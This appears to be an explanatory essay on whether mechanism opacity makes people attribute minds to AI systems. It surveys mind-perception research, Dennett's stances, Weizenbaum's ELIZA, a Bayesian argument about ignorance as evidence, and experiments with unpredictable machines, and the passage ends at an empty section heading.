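# Does being unable to explain an AI system make people see a mind in it?

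## What opacity and mind attribution mean and how they are measured

People sometimes credit machines with intentions, beliefs or feelings. Psychologists call this mind attribution, or mind perception, and have studied it with robots, gadgets, computer programs and, more recently, chatbots. One explanation is that when people cannot tell how a machine works, they explain it as they would explain a person, and so see a mind in it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this explanation worth testing, because they are hard to explain and some people think they can feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative US survey by Anthis and colleagues in which 10% of respondents believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI system was.

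### Opaque to whom?

How opaque an AI system is depends on who is trying to explain it. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters sees only the text she types and the text it returns. Comșa (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that ordinary users normally encounter an AI system only in this way, without information about its internal operations. An engineer at the company that trained the model can also read its parameters (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how input becomes output), record what happens inside the model while it answers, and alter a part to see what changes. He can therefore explain more of the same model's behaviour than she can.

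*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity to AI. A system is opaque relative to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did. The time also matters, as in the case *Update Opacity* (2026) deals with, where a developer changes a system that a user has relied on and the user cannot say why the output is different.

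AI systems can be opaque to engineers too. Zednik points out that developers usually have access to the parameter values but are still often the first to ask for explanations, because the values interact in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are understandable in principle, but not to users who lack the training, from systems built by machine learning, where some opacity often remains for everybody. The difference between user and engineer is therefore one of degree. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, also defines opacity by degree, so that a system is opaque to someone to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes.

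"I don't understand this machine" can also mean different things. One is mechanism opacity, which is not knowing the process that produces the machine's behaviour. Most owners of a pocket calculator could not describe how its circuit divides, yet they know what 84 divided by 7 will give and can make it calculate whatever they like.

Unpredictability is being unable to say what the system will do next. A listener who knows that a music player on shuffle draws songs at random cannot say which song is coming, but she can still pick any song she wants. Uncontrollability is being unable to make the system do what one wants, and it can also occur on its own. A driver who knows that a traffic light runs on a fixed timer can count down to green but cannot make the light change sooner.

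A machine that people cannot explain is usually also hard to predict and control. *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a 2010 review by Waytz, Gray and colleagues, gives the example of a car that lurches forward when the driver brakes and so might seem to have a mind of its own. The driver does not know what is wrong with the car, cannot predict what it will do next and cannot make it stop properly. If she starts talking about its moods, any of these could be the reason. An experimenter who makes a gadget behave erratically likewise cannot tell which of the three leads people to see a mind in it.

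Vaassen's definition is slightly different. It counts a device as transparent to someone to the extent that she grasps a causal explanation of its behavior, even if its mechanism remains opaque to her. For example, she can understand that turning a volume switch changes the loudness in proportion without understanding the parts that connect the two. Similarly, a chatbot user can learn which phrasings get good answers without understanding how the chatbot produces them.

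### What people attribute

Attributing a mind to something means ascribing mental capacities to it, such as intentions, beliefs or feelings. Anthropomorphism is the broader tendency to ascribe any human characteristic to something that is not human. Someone who sees a face in a car's headlights anthropomorphises the car but need not think it has a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots with face-like features. Not every researcher uses the terms this way. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that studies vary considerably in how they describe and approach mental state attribution.

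*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested whether people see mind as a single quality that a frog has less of than an adult, using 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters two at a time, 78 pairs in all, on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six personal judgments. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The researchers grouped together capacities on which the characters ranked in a similar order, and found two groups. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel and be conscious, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others, and accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others, and accounted for 8%.

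The split between experience and agency is less clean than its later use suggests. In the supplementary tables, Gray and colleagues report how closely each capacity tracked each dimension, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Hunger scored 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency. Consciousness, the capacity people argue about most in connection with AI, tracked both dimensions about equally, scoring 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

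Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected to comparing characters on one capacity at a time. They argued that this method shows how people sort beings, not which capacities people think belong together. In their first study, each participant instead rated a single being, either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The same three groups of capacities emerged across four studies: body (hunger, pain), heart (guilt, pride, embarrassment) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices). When they used the older procedure, they got the older result, so the two findings answer different questions and don't really conflict. "Having intentions" belonged about equally to all three groups. This is awkward for research on machines, because a person who says that a robot intends something has not said much about what other capacities it has.

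Machines have usually scored higher on agency than on experience. Ladak and colleagues report that Kismet was rated between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and level with a dead person on experience. In their own study, 975 US adults rated 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, from 0 to 100. The AI systems' agency scores ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. An adult human scored 94. Despite having the lowest agency score, Jennie scored highest of the AI systems on experience, with 17. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, with 5, and the human scored 97. ChatGPT's experience score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. This is compatible with the 10% who called ChatGPT sentient, because a low average can include a minority who sincerely hold that view.

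### The instruments

In their 2025 study, Ladak and colleagues used a short scale on which participants rated the extent to which an entity can make plans and work towards goals, exercise self-control, experience pain, and experience pleasure. Researchers can use such scales to detect small differences and to report agency and experience separately. The ratings also depend on what the rater has seen. Ladak and colleagues' participants read a two-sentence description and looked at a picture, whereas in a study by Jacobs and colleagues, ratings of ChatGPT rose for both agency and experience after people read its replies to three brief prompts.

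Robot researchers often use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Newer work on language models, such as *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), still cites it. The questionnaire measures anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. None of these is quite the same as mind attribution, because a person can find a robot likeable, safe and even intelligent, in the sense of good at its job, while thinking it has no mind. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires on the minds of humanoid robots and kept 11. Even those mostly treated mind attribution as one factor among others.

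Another measure is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it thinking?" It gives a percentage that is easy to understand, but people who are unsure have no answer that fits, and the result depends heavily on how respondents interpret the word. Researchers rarely define thinking, and many people say a computer is thinking when they mean that it is slow. For sentience, Anthis and colleagues did give their respondents a definition: "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences".

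Indirect measures do not ask people whether they see a mind in a robot. Instead, researchers analyse the words people use to describe it, time their reactions, or record activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that a review by Waytz and colleagues connects with perceiving other minds. These measures are only loosely tied to mind attribution. The review also describes part of that region responding when people think about their own present preferences, so activity there is consistent with seeing a mind in a robot but does not establish it.

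### Figures of speech

Participants who agree that "the robot believes this is an apple" may mean different things. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, distinguishes four views that would all lead to the same answer. A realist thinks the robot has the belief. A fictionalist thinks it has the belief only in the way that a character in a story does. A reductionist thinks something non-mental in the machine makes the sentence true. An instrumentalist talks this way because it helps to predict the robot, without holding that the belief exists. Datteri doubts that anyone can properly attribute a belief without some commitment to its reality, and complains that few robot studies have asked people directly about that commitment.

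This matters for the question of opacity because a questionnaire could give engineers and users the same score even if engineers use mental language figuratively and users mean it literally. Comșa observes that saying a chatbot "knows" or "thinks" something is already common, and Freire and colleagues find experts prone to such language too. The boundary between figurative and literal use also shifts. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn on metaphors that become so common that people forget they are metaphors. A person may also be somewhere in between, rejecting the idea that the chatbot is conscious but unable to shake off the feeling of talking to someone. Comșa compares this state to a persistent illusion.

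In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tried to find out whether people speak literally when they say that a robot knows something. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who was either an employee, a company or a robot, and who spread a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Participants then rated whether Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, "knew" it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. They were unwilling to downgrade the robot's knowledge to the metaphorical kind, which is some evidence that they meant it literally. But the story introduced the robot as one "who can take his own decisions", and half of the versions stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so participants who agreed that he knew may have been repeating what they had read.

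### The hypothesis

The claim under test is causal, and its exact form is this:

> With a system's behaviour held constant, the less a person can explain that behaviour, the more mind the person attributes to the system.

Here, "explain" means giving a mechanism explanation, one that cites the process behind the output. Zednik also counts explanations that cite reasons as legitimate. For example, "It moved there so that I could not win" explains a chess program's move, but it also attributes a goal to the program. If such reason explanations counted here, a person who saw a mind in every system could also explain every system, and the hypothesis would fail by definition. Lacking a mechanism explanation may lead people to see a mind because they want to predict and control their surroundings (effectance motivation) and because it is useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires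 (the intentional stance).

Vaassen uses an account of causation on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while other causes stay the same, goes with a change in the second. To test the hypothesis this way, researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and show both the same conversation with the same chatbot. One group would then get an explanation of how the program produced its replies, and the other an equally long text about something else. After checking that the first group can explain the replies better than the second, researchers would measure how much agency and experience each group attributes to the chatbot. Lower ratings in the first group would support the hypothesis. Ratings that stayed the same or rose despite better understanding would count against it. A drop in agency alone would support a narrower claim about planning, not feeling.

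Even this design has weaknesses. If participants did not understand the explanation, unchanged ratings would not show whether opacity affects mind attribution. People who learn how the system works may also predict it better, so a drop in mind ratings might come from predictability rather than reduced opacity. A third group that learns the pattern of outputs, but not what produces it, would help separate the two. Participants who read that the chatbot is "just statistics" can also easily guess which answer the experimenter wants.

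A correlation between poor understanding and mind attribution would tell us little about whether the first causes the second. People rated Cicero higher in agency than the Roomba, and it is surely harder to explain, but it also negotiates and deceives, which is reason enough to think of it as a planner. Comparing people instead of machines does not help much, because engineers also differ from other users in schooling, vocabulary and whatever led them to become engineers. Seeing a mind could also cause poor understanding, since someone who already takes a chatbot for a person has little reason to find out how it works.

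## Why an unexplained machine might seem to have a mind

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner buys a dark rug, and that evening the machine rolls up to the rug, stops and backs away. She wants to know whether this will happen again. A technician would think of the sensors on the machine's underside, which keep it from falling down stairs but can register a dark surface as a drop. The owner has never heard of these sensors, but she knows a lot about people, and a person who walks up to something, stops and backs away usually dislikes or fears it. So she decides that the vacuum cleaner doesn't like the rug. This makes sense of what happened, and she correctly predicts that the machine will avoid the rug the next day.

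This explanation of her conclusion comes from a theory of anthropomorphism that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. The theory has three factors, and the relevant one here is effectance motivation. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) takes the term from the psychologist Robert White and argues that people who want to predict, understand or control something are more likely to see it as human. The other two factors are sociality motivation, the desire for company and belonging, and how easily the idea of a human comes to mind. A lonely owner would be more likely to see a companion in the vacuum cleaner, and this could be true even if she had read the manual.

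*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the knowledge factor as the availability of knowledge about things that do not think like people. Knowing about the sensors would therefore remove the owner's puzzle and also give her something other than people to reason from. If she saw less of a mind in the machine after a technician explained the sensors, either effect could be the reason.

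The process also needs unpredictable behaviour to start it, and mechanism opacity then lets it continue. A pocket calculator that gives the expected answers gives its owner nothing to explain, so mechanism opacity alone should not make her see a mind in it. The theory therefore supports the hypothesis under test only for behaviour that people want to explain and can't.

Waytz finds an early version of the idea in David Hume, who wrote in 1757 that people in "absolute ignorance of causes", and anxious about their future, come to believe in invisible powers with thoughts and passions. Hume called this tendency universal, but Waytz thinks that people see minds in things only when something triggers them to. His modern example is the trained tiger that attacked Roy Horn during a show in 2003. The comedian Chris Rock said that the tiger "went tiger", but many people said that it had gone crazy.

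Waytz suggests several ways that thinking about people could make a machine's behaviour clearer, and these can operate together. A motive can connect separate events, so that an observer who sees a machine approach, stop and retreat understands all three as avoidance. If the machine does want something, knowing what it wants also lets an observer predict what it will do next. And people use familiar things to reason about unfamiliar ones, and what they know best is themselves.

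The evidence for the idea about patterns is indirect. Waytz cites experiments by Whitson and Galinsky in which people saw more objects in images of fuzzy dots after being made to feel a lack of control, but seeing an object is different from seeing a mind. He also cites Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 animation of moving shapes, which all but one of 30 viewers described as a human drama. Heider thought they did so because, without motives, the film would have been a chaos of unconnected movements. Another possible explanation is that the shapes simply moved the way people do.

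The last step is feeling that the behaviour makes sense, which people can do even if they are wrong. Waytz reports that people felt they understood things such as a puppy and a mobile alarm clock better after describing them in human terms, but leaves open whether this gave them any real mastery. Such descriptions may instead give people false confidence. In research he cites on the stock market, descriptions in human terms made people more inclined to expect a trend to continue. The vacuum cleaner's owner was right about the rug because a dark surface sets off the sensors every time, but for the same reason, trying to get the machine used to the rug gradually would not work.

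### Dennett's three stances

Waytz groups the philosopher Daniel Dennett with Hume and Heider, but Dennett's argument differs from theirs and leads to the opposite conclusion about opacity. His intentional stance only superficially resembles what the owner did.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances a chess player could take to predict a computer opponent's moves. She could take the physical stance and use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace each input through the circuits until the computer prints a move. This would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. With the design stance, she would ignore the physical details and assume that every part will do its job. If she knew the program, she could then follow its instructions to the next move. Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that most people predict alarm clocks this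 way, without caring whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, she would treat the computer as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect the move that best serves those wants.

Not knowing how a machine works plays a part in seeing a mind in it. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to look for the most rational move. Waytz later listed as an open question whether anthropomorphising a chess computer makes a person more likely to beat it. Dennett's answer was in effect yes, provided that the player attributes only rationality, information and goals to the computer, since attributing spite to it would not help.

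However, ignorance explains only why someone would adopt the intentional stance. For Dennett, its predictive power is what justifies it. He gives the lectern in a lecture hall as a case where the stance fails. One could treat the lectern as an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everybody already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. The same holds for someone who knows nothing about carpentry, so ignorance alone is not a reason to credit the lectern with beliefs.

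The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do, particle by particle, without thinking about beliefs. They would see people as engineers see thermostats, and it would seem that people have beliefs only in the eyes of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict every movement of his fingers on the phone, yet fail to see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

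In another of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner gets a phone call from someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine on the way. A human listener predicts from this that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating what happens at every junction on the route.

For Dennett, learning how a machine works does not show that it has no beliefs. He thinks it would be intolerable to hold that something is a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. In 1971 he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to a chess computer helps to predict its behaviour, whatever one calls the things ascribed. By 1981 he went further, holding that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

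Dennett's account and the three-factor theory differ on broken machines. The intentional stance assumes that a system works well and chooses sensibly, so it doesn't suit a car that lurches forward when the driver brakes. Dennett reserves the physical stance for breakdowns because only that stance can predict them. Under the three-factor theory, however, effectance motivation should lead people to talk about the lurching car's moods. If people see more mind in a gadget because it malfunctions, they are either using Dennett's strategy badly or doing something else.

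Dennett's intentional stance also involves attributing agency much more than feelings. A player can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, but Dennett was careful not to claim that she regards it as she would a conscious creature.

### Weizenbaum's prediction

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people stop seeing a program as intelligent once they understand how it works. He wrote ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. His paper on the program, *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that once somebody explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". In his account, the observer sees a collection of simple procedures, thinks "I could have written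 that", and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

He then explained ELIZA so that readers would do this. The program searches each sentence for keywords and applies a rule attached to the most important one it finds. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it needs to recognise only "I am". It can then add the rest of the sentence to "How long have you been", producing a sympathetic question without using the meaning of "unhappy". If it finds no keyword, it prints a generic remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

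Weizenbaum suggested that people who understand how a program works will think it less intelligent than people who have seen only its output do, but he offered this as an observation and reported no experiment. Someone who learns how ELIZA works also learns more than the fact that it has a mechanism, because she sees how little that mechanism does. Seeing this would lower her opinion of the program even if knowing that it had a mechanism did not. An explanation of a large language model may not have the same effect, because nobody can look through its parameters and think "I could have written that".

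Weizenbaum also noticed how much the users contributed. ELIZA did best when they were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The vacuum cleaner's owner did much the same when she supplied a motive for an odd response, though ELIZA's users already knew what kind of person to imagine.

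### Rival accounts

Weizenbaum's remark and the three-factor theory both imply that people will often see less of a mind in a machine once they learn how it works. But some accounts that give ignorance a smaller role imply this too, so finding such a drop would not show which account is right.

On one account, people see minds by default and correct themselves later. Baker and colleagues find this idea in the three-factor theory itself, though Waytz insists that people need a trigger. Baker and colleagues also find it in Barrett and Lanman's proposal that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a readiness to take even ambiguous events as the work of an agent. If this is right, the owner saw some mind in her vacuum cleaner on its first day, when it had done nothing odd. Learning about the sensors would help her correct that impression, but only if she had enough attention and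 motivation to apply what she learned.

A result that Waytz cites in support of effectance motivation fits the default account at least as well. Adults under cognitive load, who have less attention to spare, are more likely to accept that somebody intended natural events. Load makes it harder for them to correct a first impression, but there is no obvious reason why it would make them more eager to understand such events.

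The default view is still widely held, according to Phillips and de Visser (2026) in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. They suggest that people may attribute less to robots as they come to understand how the machines work, though some people will change less than others. In their example, an observer who knows about robot design may realise that a robot doesn't see with its eyes and that the designer added them to put people at ease. But she could know why the robot looks as it does without being able to explain any of its behaviour.

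Baker and colleagues doubt that people always begin by seeing a mind. They describe studies by Levin and colleagues in which participants heard that a person, a computer or a robot had chosen one of two objects on a table, and that the objects had then swapped places. Someone who wanted the object itself would choose it again in its new place. Participants' predictions of the next choice differed strongly between the person and the machines. They attributed more goals to the robot only after closely watching it make a series of choices. In a related study, participants who answered quickly separated humans from machines more sharply than those who took longer, which is the reverse of what we would expect if people saw minds by default.

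If people start out treating a machine as a machine, an explanation could raise mind attribution by making them think harder about what the machine does, or lower it by exposing the machine's limits. Baker and colleagues report evidence of mind attribution shifting in both directions. In their own two online experiments, participants wrote reasons for or against believing in God, an exercise meant to create conflicting thoughts. They then watched a short video of a robot whose behaviour might or might not have been intentional. Those who reported more mental conflict attributed more mind to the robot. In an earlier study, where people worked alongside a very limited robot among simulated casualties, those with more conflict attributed fewer intentions to computers.

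The difference is plausible, since the limited robot could not perceive the casualties. But an explanation that fits either result is hard to test unless researchers predict which one they will find. The online experiments also measured how conflicted people felt and did not vary what they knew about the robot's workings, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of opacity.

Haslam, in *People think tools are people*, a summary of a paper from 2023, suggests that people see minds in tools because it saves them the trouble of understanding how the tools work. He uses the term "machination" for the mistake of treating a tool as a cooperative partner. Someone who treats a printer as a partner needn't worry about what goes on inside it as long as it works, but she feels betrayed when it stops. Machination differs from effectance motivation, in which people see a mind in a machine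 because they are trying to understand it.

Haslam distinguishes machination from Dennett's intentional stance. In machination, people attribute wants but not beliefs to a tool, only while they are using it, and they do so by mistake and without noticing. A questionnaire that participants fill in afterwards could therefore miss it. Haslam expects stress and lack of time to make machination more common and knowledge to make it rarer. Someone who can fix a dead Bluetooth speaker by reattaching a wire may still shout at her car, but she sees the speaker as a set of parts, while her friends blame it for ruining the picnic.

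This is still more a proposal than a finding. Haslam's main example is that people who learn to open a box by watching someone also copy useless steps, such as tapping the lid with a stick. He suggests they may be doing what the tool "wants". They may equally be doing what they think the demonstrator wants, even after the demonstrator has left the room.

### Is not knowing a reason to see a mind?

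However people come to the conclusion that an unexplained machine has a mind, that conclusion may be poorly supported. Suppose a person gives a system a 5% chance of having a mind before she tries to explain it. Suppose also that she could not explain 95% of the systems that have minds and 90% of those that don't. These numbers are only an illustration, but 90% is plausible because most people cannot explain most of the machines they use.

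Out of 2,000 such systems, 100 would have minds, and she would fail to explain 95 of them. The other 1,900 would have none, and she would fail to explain 1,710 of those. So she would fail with 1,805 systems altogether, of which 95 have minds. As a formula:

> P(mind, given that she cannot explain it) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.053

Her failure to explain the system should raise her estimate that it has a mind only from 5% to about 5.3%. The size of the increase depends on how often she also fails to explain mindless systems, not on how baffled she feels. If she could explain all but 5% of mindless systems, the same failure would raise her estimate from 5% to 50%. An expert's failure could therefore be strong evidence where a layperson's is not. But an expert's failure to explain a large language model isn't much evidence of a mind, because even the developers of these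 models often fail, for reasons that have nothing to do with minds.

The best reply is that people seldom reason from ignorance alone. The owner couldn't explain the vacuum cleaner, but she found that "it doesn't like the rug" predicted what it did, and predictive success is Dennett's criterion. Looking for a simple mechanism and not finding one can also be informative. If somebody had examined ELIZA thoroughly and ruled out keywords and stock phrases, there would have been more reason to think it understood its users.

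Both points are fair, but each time the evidence is something a person has found out, and her lack of an explanation adds little to it. To count as evidence of a mind, the successful prediction must also favour a mind over the alternatives. A vacuum cleaner with drop sensors and no dislikes would avoid the dark rug just as reliably, so predicting this correctly gives the owner no reason to attribute it to dislike rather than to sensors.

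### Explaining and explaining away

Being able to explain a system is also weaker evidence that it has no mind than it might seem. With the same numbers, the person can explain 5 of the 100 systems that have minds and 190 of the 1,900 that don't. A system she can explain therefore has a 5 in 195 chance of having a mind, or about 2.6%, which is roughly half the 5% she started with. The chance falls only because the example assumes that minds are harder to explain than other things. If she could explain minds as often as anything else, explaining a system would not change the chance that it has one.

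Human brains have mechanisms too. If a neuroscientist traced the effects of a burn from the skin to the brain and then to the muscles that produce a cry, she would have explained the cry, but nobody would conclude that the burn had not hurt.

Dennett uses a thermostat to make a similar point about beliefs. He half-jokingly grants an ordinary thermostat half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states have very little to do with heat in particular. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do unchanged, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room. An engineer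 could build and fully understand both devices, and in Dennett's view she would still have more reason to attribute beliefs to the complex one.

Weizenbaum's side can fairly reply that some explanations do remove a reason for seeing a mind. ELIZA's question about being unhappy looked like a sign of understanding, but the rule behind it would have turned any words after "I am" into a question of the same form. Once someone knows this, the question is no longer evidence of understanding. If it was her only reason for believing that ELIZA understood, she should return to what she thought before the conversation. Dennett mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Physics explains the lightning's path without any wanting, and so removes the only reason for saying that it wants something.

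An explanation counts against a mind, then, if it accounts for the behaviour that suggested a mind without assuming there is one. The vacuum cleaner's drop sensors provide such an explanation. "It's only electrical signals between cells" doesn't provide one for a person, because it names a kind of process without showing how that process leads to anything she does or whether it involves thought. "It's just statistics" fails to explain a chatbot's replies for the same reason. Someone who stops seeing a mind in the chatbot on that basis may be right, but she still can't explain what it wrote.

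## Experiments with unpredictable and uncontrollable machines

If people see minds in machines because they want to predict and control those machines, an unpredictable machine should seem to have more of a mind than a predictable one. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported six studies that supported this account. Later experiments with robots have given weaker results. Nearly all of this research changes how a machine behaves, or how much people want to predict it, without telling them any more about how it works.

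### Gadgets, robots and a cash incentive

The first study was a survey about participants' own computers. According to Waytz, the more often people said their computer malfunctioned, the more they thought of it as having a mind. The link therefore holds for machines people own and rely on, not just odd laboratory devices. But English speakers say almost anything has "a mind of its own" when it won't do what they want, so someone who says this about her computer may only be reporting its faults a second time. People who already see a mind in their computer may also be quicker to call a delay a malfunction. This seems less likely, because *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* cites evidence that anthropomorphising something makes it seem more predictable, which should lead such people to report fewer faults.

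In the second study, participants read about gadgets that were either within or outside the user's control. They attributed more mental states to the gadgets outside the user's control. The experimenters decided which gadgets these were, so the result could not come from a difference between people with good computers and people with bad ones. It also did not depend on the frustration of a real breakdown, since participants only read about the gadgets.

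Waytz describes the gadgets as differing in predictability, but the study cannot separate predictability from control. The descriptions may also have suggested the answer, because saying that a device acts regardless of what its owner does comes close to saying that it has a will.

When the comparison was repeated during brain scans, unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions that people use to think about mental states. This makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. It does not establish that they saw a mind, because an unpredictable gadget may simply give people more to think about.

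The fourth study used a robot that answered questions with yes or no. Participants attributed more mental states to it when its answers were evenly balanced, and therefore hard to predict, than when they were lopsided enough to guess. This shows that the effect does not depend on reading a description of a wilful gadget. However, participants may have seen more mind in the balanced robot because it appeared to respond to what people asked. A robot that says yes to nearly everything seems to be ignoring the questions, while one that gives both answers seems to be considering them. Researchers could test this explanation with a robot that said yes to every question about animals and no to every other question, because its answers could be balanced, responsive and easy to predict. If people saw as much mind in that robot as in the unpredictable one, unpredictability would not explain the result.

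The fifth study is the best evidence that motivation matters. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting what it would do. That group anthropomorphised the robot more. The robot was the same for both groups, so its behaviour alone cannot explain the result. But people who are trying to win money also watch more carefully, and in the studies by Levin and colleagues, close watching was enough to make people attribute more goals to a robot. The researchers could have tested whether attention explained the result by paying a third group to count the robot's movements, which requires attention but no prediction.

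The two groups in the payment study also knew equally little about how the robot worked, but they differed in how much mind they attributed to it. Opacity alone therefore doesn't determine how much mind people see in a machine.

In the sixth study, mentioned earlier, people rated their understanding of things such as a puppy more highly after describing them in human terms. This is evidence that such descriptions make people feel less puzzled. But participants watched four short films and had to describe two in human terms and two objectively, so the objective descriptions may have lowered the ratings instead. Trying to describe a robot's movements without mentioning any purpose can show people how little they know about them.

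The studies show that unpredictability and the wish to predict can each increase mind attribution. They don't establish Waytz's stronger conclusion that the wish for mastery is "a primary determinant" of anthropomorphism, because none of them compares these effects with those of a human face or voice. Waytz's account also gives only the direction of each result, not its size, so these causes could be consistent but minor.

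### Taking control away

Waytz also cites experiments in which people lost control of something or got a bad result. In one, by Barrett and Johnson, participants described marbles that an electromagnet moved. Those who operated the magnet rarely said the marbles intended anything, while those who didn't operate it said so significantly more often. Waytz's explanation is that people with control could predict the marbles' movements and so didn't need to attribute intentions to them.

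There are simpler explanations. Someone who operates the magnet controls the marbles, can predict their movements and knows what is causing them. Because she decides where the marbles go, she also knows that the intention behind their movements is her own. People who lose control of a chatbot or a vacuum cleaner are in a different position, because they usually didn't know how it worked to begin with.

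In another set of experiments, by Morewedge, participants played games for money against an unknown opponent. They were more likely to think their opponent was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost money or received an unfair share. Waytz suggests that people look harder for an explanation when something bad happens. This may be true, but an unfair offer is also fairly good evidence of a human opponent, because a person, unlike a computer, has a reason to keep the money. A player could reason this way without any particular wish for control.

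A study with dogs comes closer to testing unpredictability. Participants watched a video of two dogs and were more likely to anthropomorphise the one that moved less predictably. Those who generally had a strong desire for control were more likely to anthropomorphise both dogs. If the desire for control works by making unpredictable behaviour more troubling, we would expect it to matter mainly for the less predictable dog. Perhaps these participants found both dogs too unpredictable, or perhaps they differ from others in some way the study did not measure.

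Lack of control in one part of life may also affect what people believe about something unrelated. The review by Waytz and colleagues reports that people who think about times when they lacked control become more likely to believe in a controlling God who can plan and intend. This is weak support for a similar effect with machines, because believing in such a God can reassure people that somebody is in charge, whereas believing that a machine has a will of its own adds to the things they don't control.

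### Does the wish for control make people see agency?

Knowing a machine's plans helps more in predicting what it will do next than knowing its feelings. We might therefore expect the wish for control to raise perceived agency more than perceived experience. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, tested this idea with countries instead of machines. They asked US residents to imagine working for a government agency. Some had to predict what a rival country would do next, and the others had to establish friendly relations with it.

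In the first experiment, 77 participants ranked six mental capacities by their importance to the task, with 1 as the most important. Those who had to predict the country's actions gave agency-related capacities an average rank of 2.40, while those who had to befriend the country gave them 3.01. In the second, 224 participants divided an imaginary 100 million dollars between task forces that would investigate the country's mental capacities. Those who had to predict its actions spent about 66 million on agency, and the others about 60 million. A third experiment, in which 306 participants considered China, gave a similar result.

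These experiments measured what people wanted to find out about a mind, not how much mind they thought was there. An intelligence officer who isn't sure whether a country can plan might spend most of her budget on finding out. The measures also forced participants to trade agency against experience, so one could rise only if the other fell.

The fourth experiment avoided both problems by asking 296 participants to rate Iran's agency and experience separately on seven-point scales. Participants first had to suggest ways for the United States either to predict and control Iran or to cooperate with it. The main analysis left out 78 people who had not completed this task. Average agency ratings were 5.38 in the predict-and-control group and 5.31 in the cooperation group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average experience ratings were 4.22 and 4.63, a larger difference that just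 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

When Waytz and Young measured attribution directly, people who wanted control did not see more agency in Iran than people who wanted to cooperate. They did see less capacity for feeling, but the experiment had no group with neither aim, so wanting control may have lowered perceived feeling or wanting cooperation may have raised it. People may also already think of governments as planners, which would leave less room for an increase in perceived agency than there would be with an alarm clock. There is currently no good evidence that wanting to control a machine makes people see agency in it more than experience.

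### Robots in pictures and in the room

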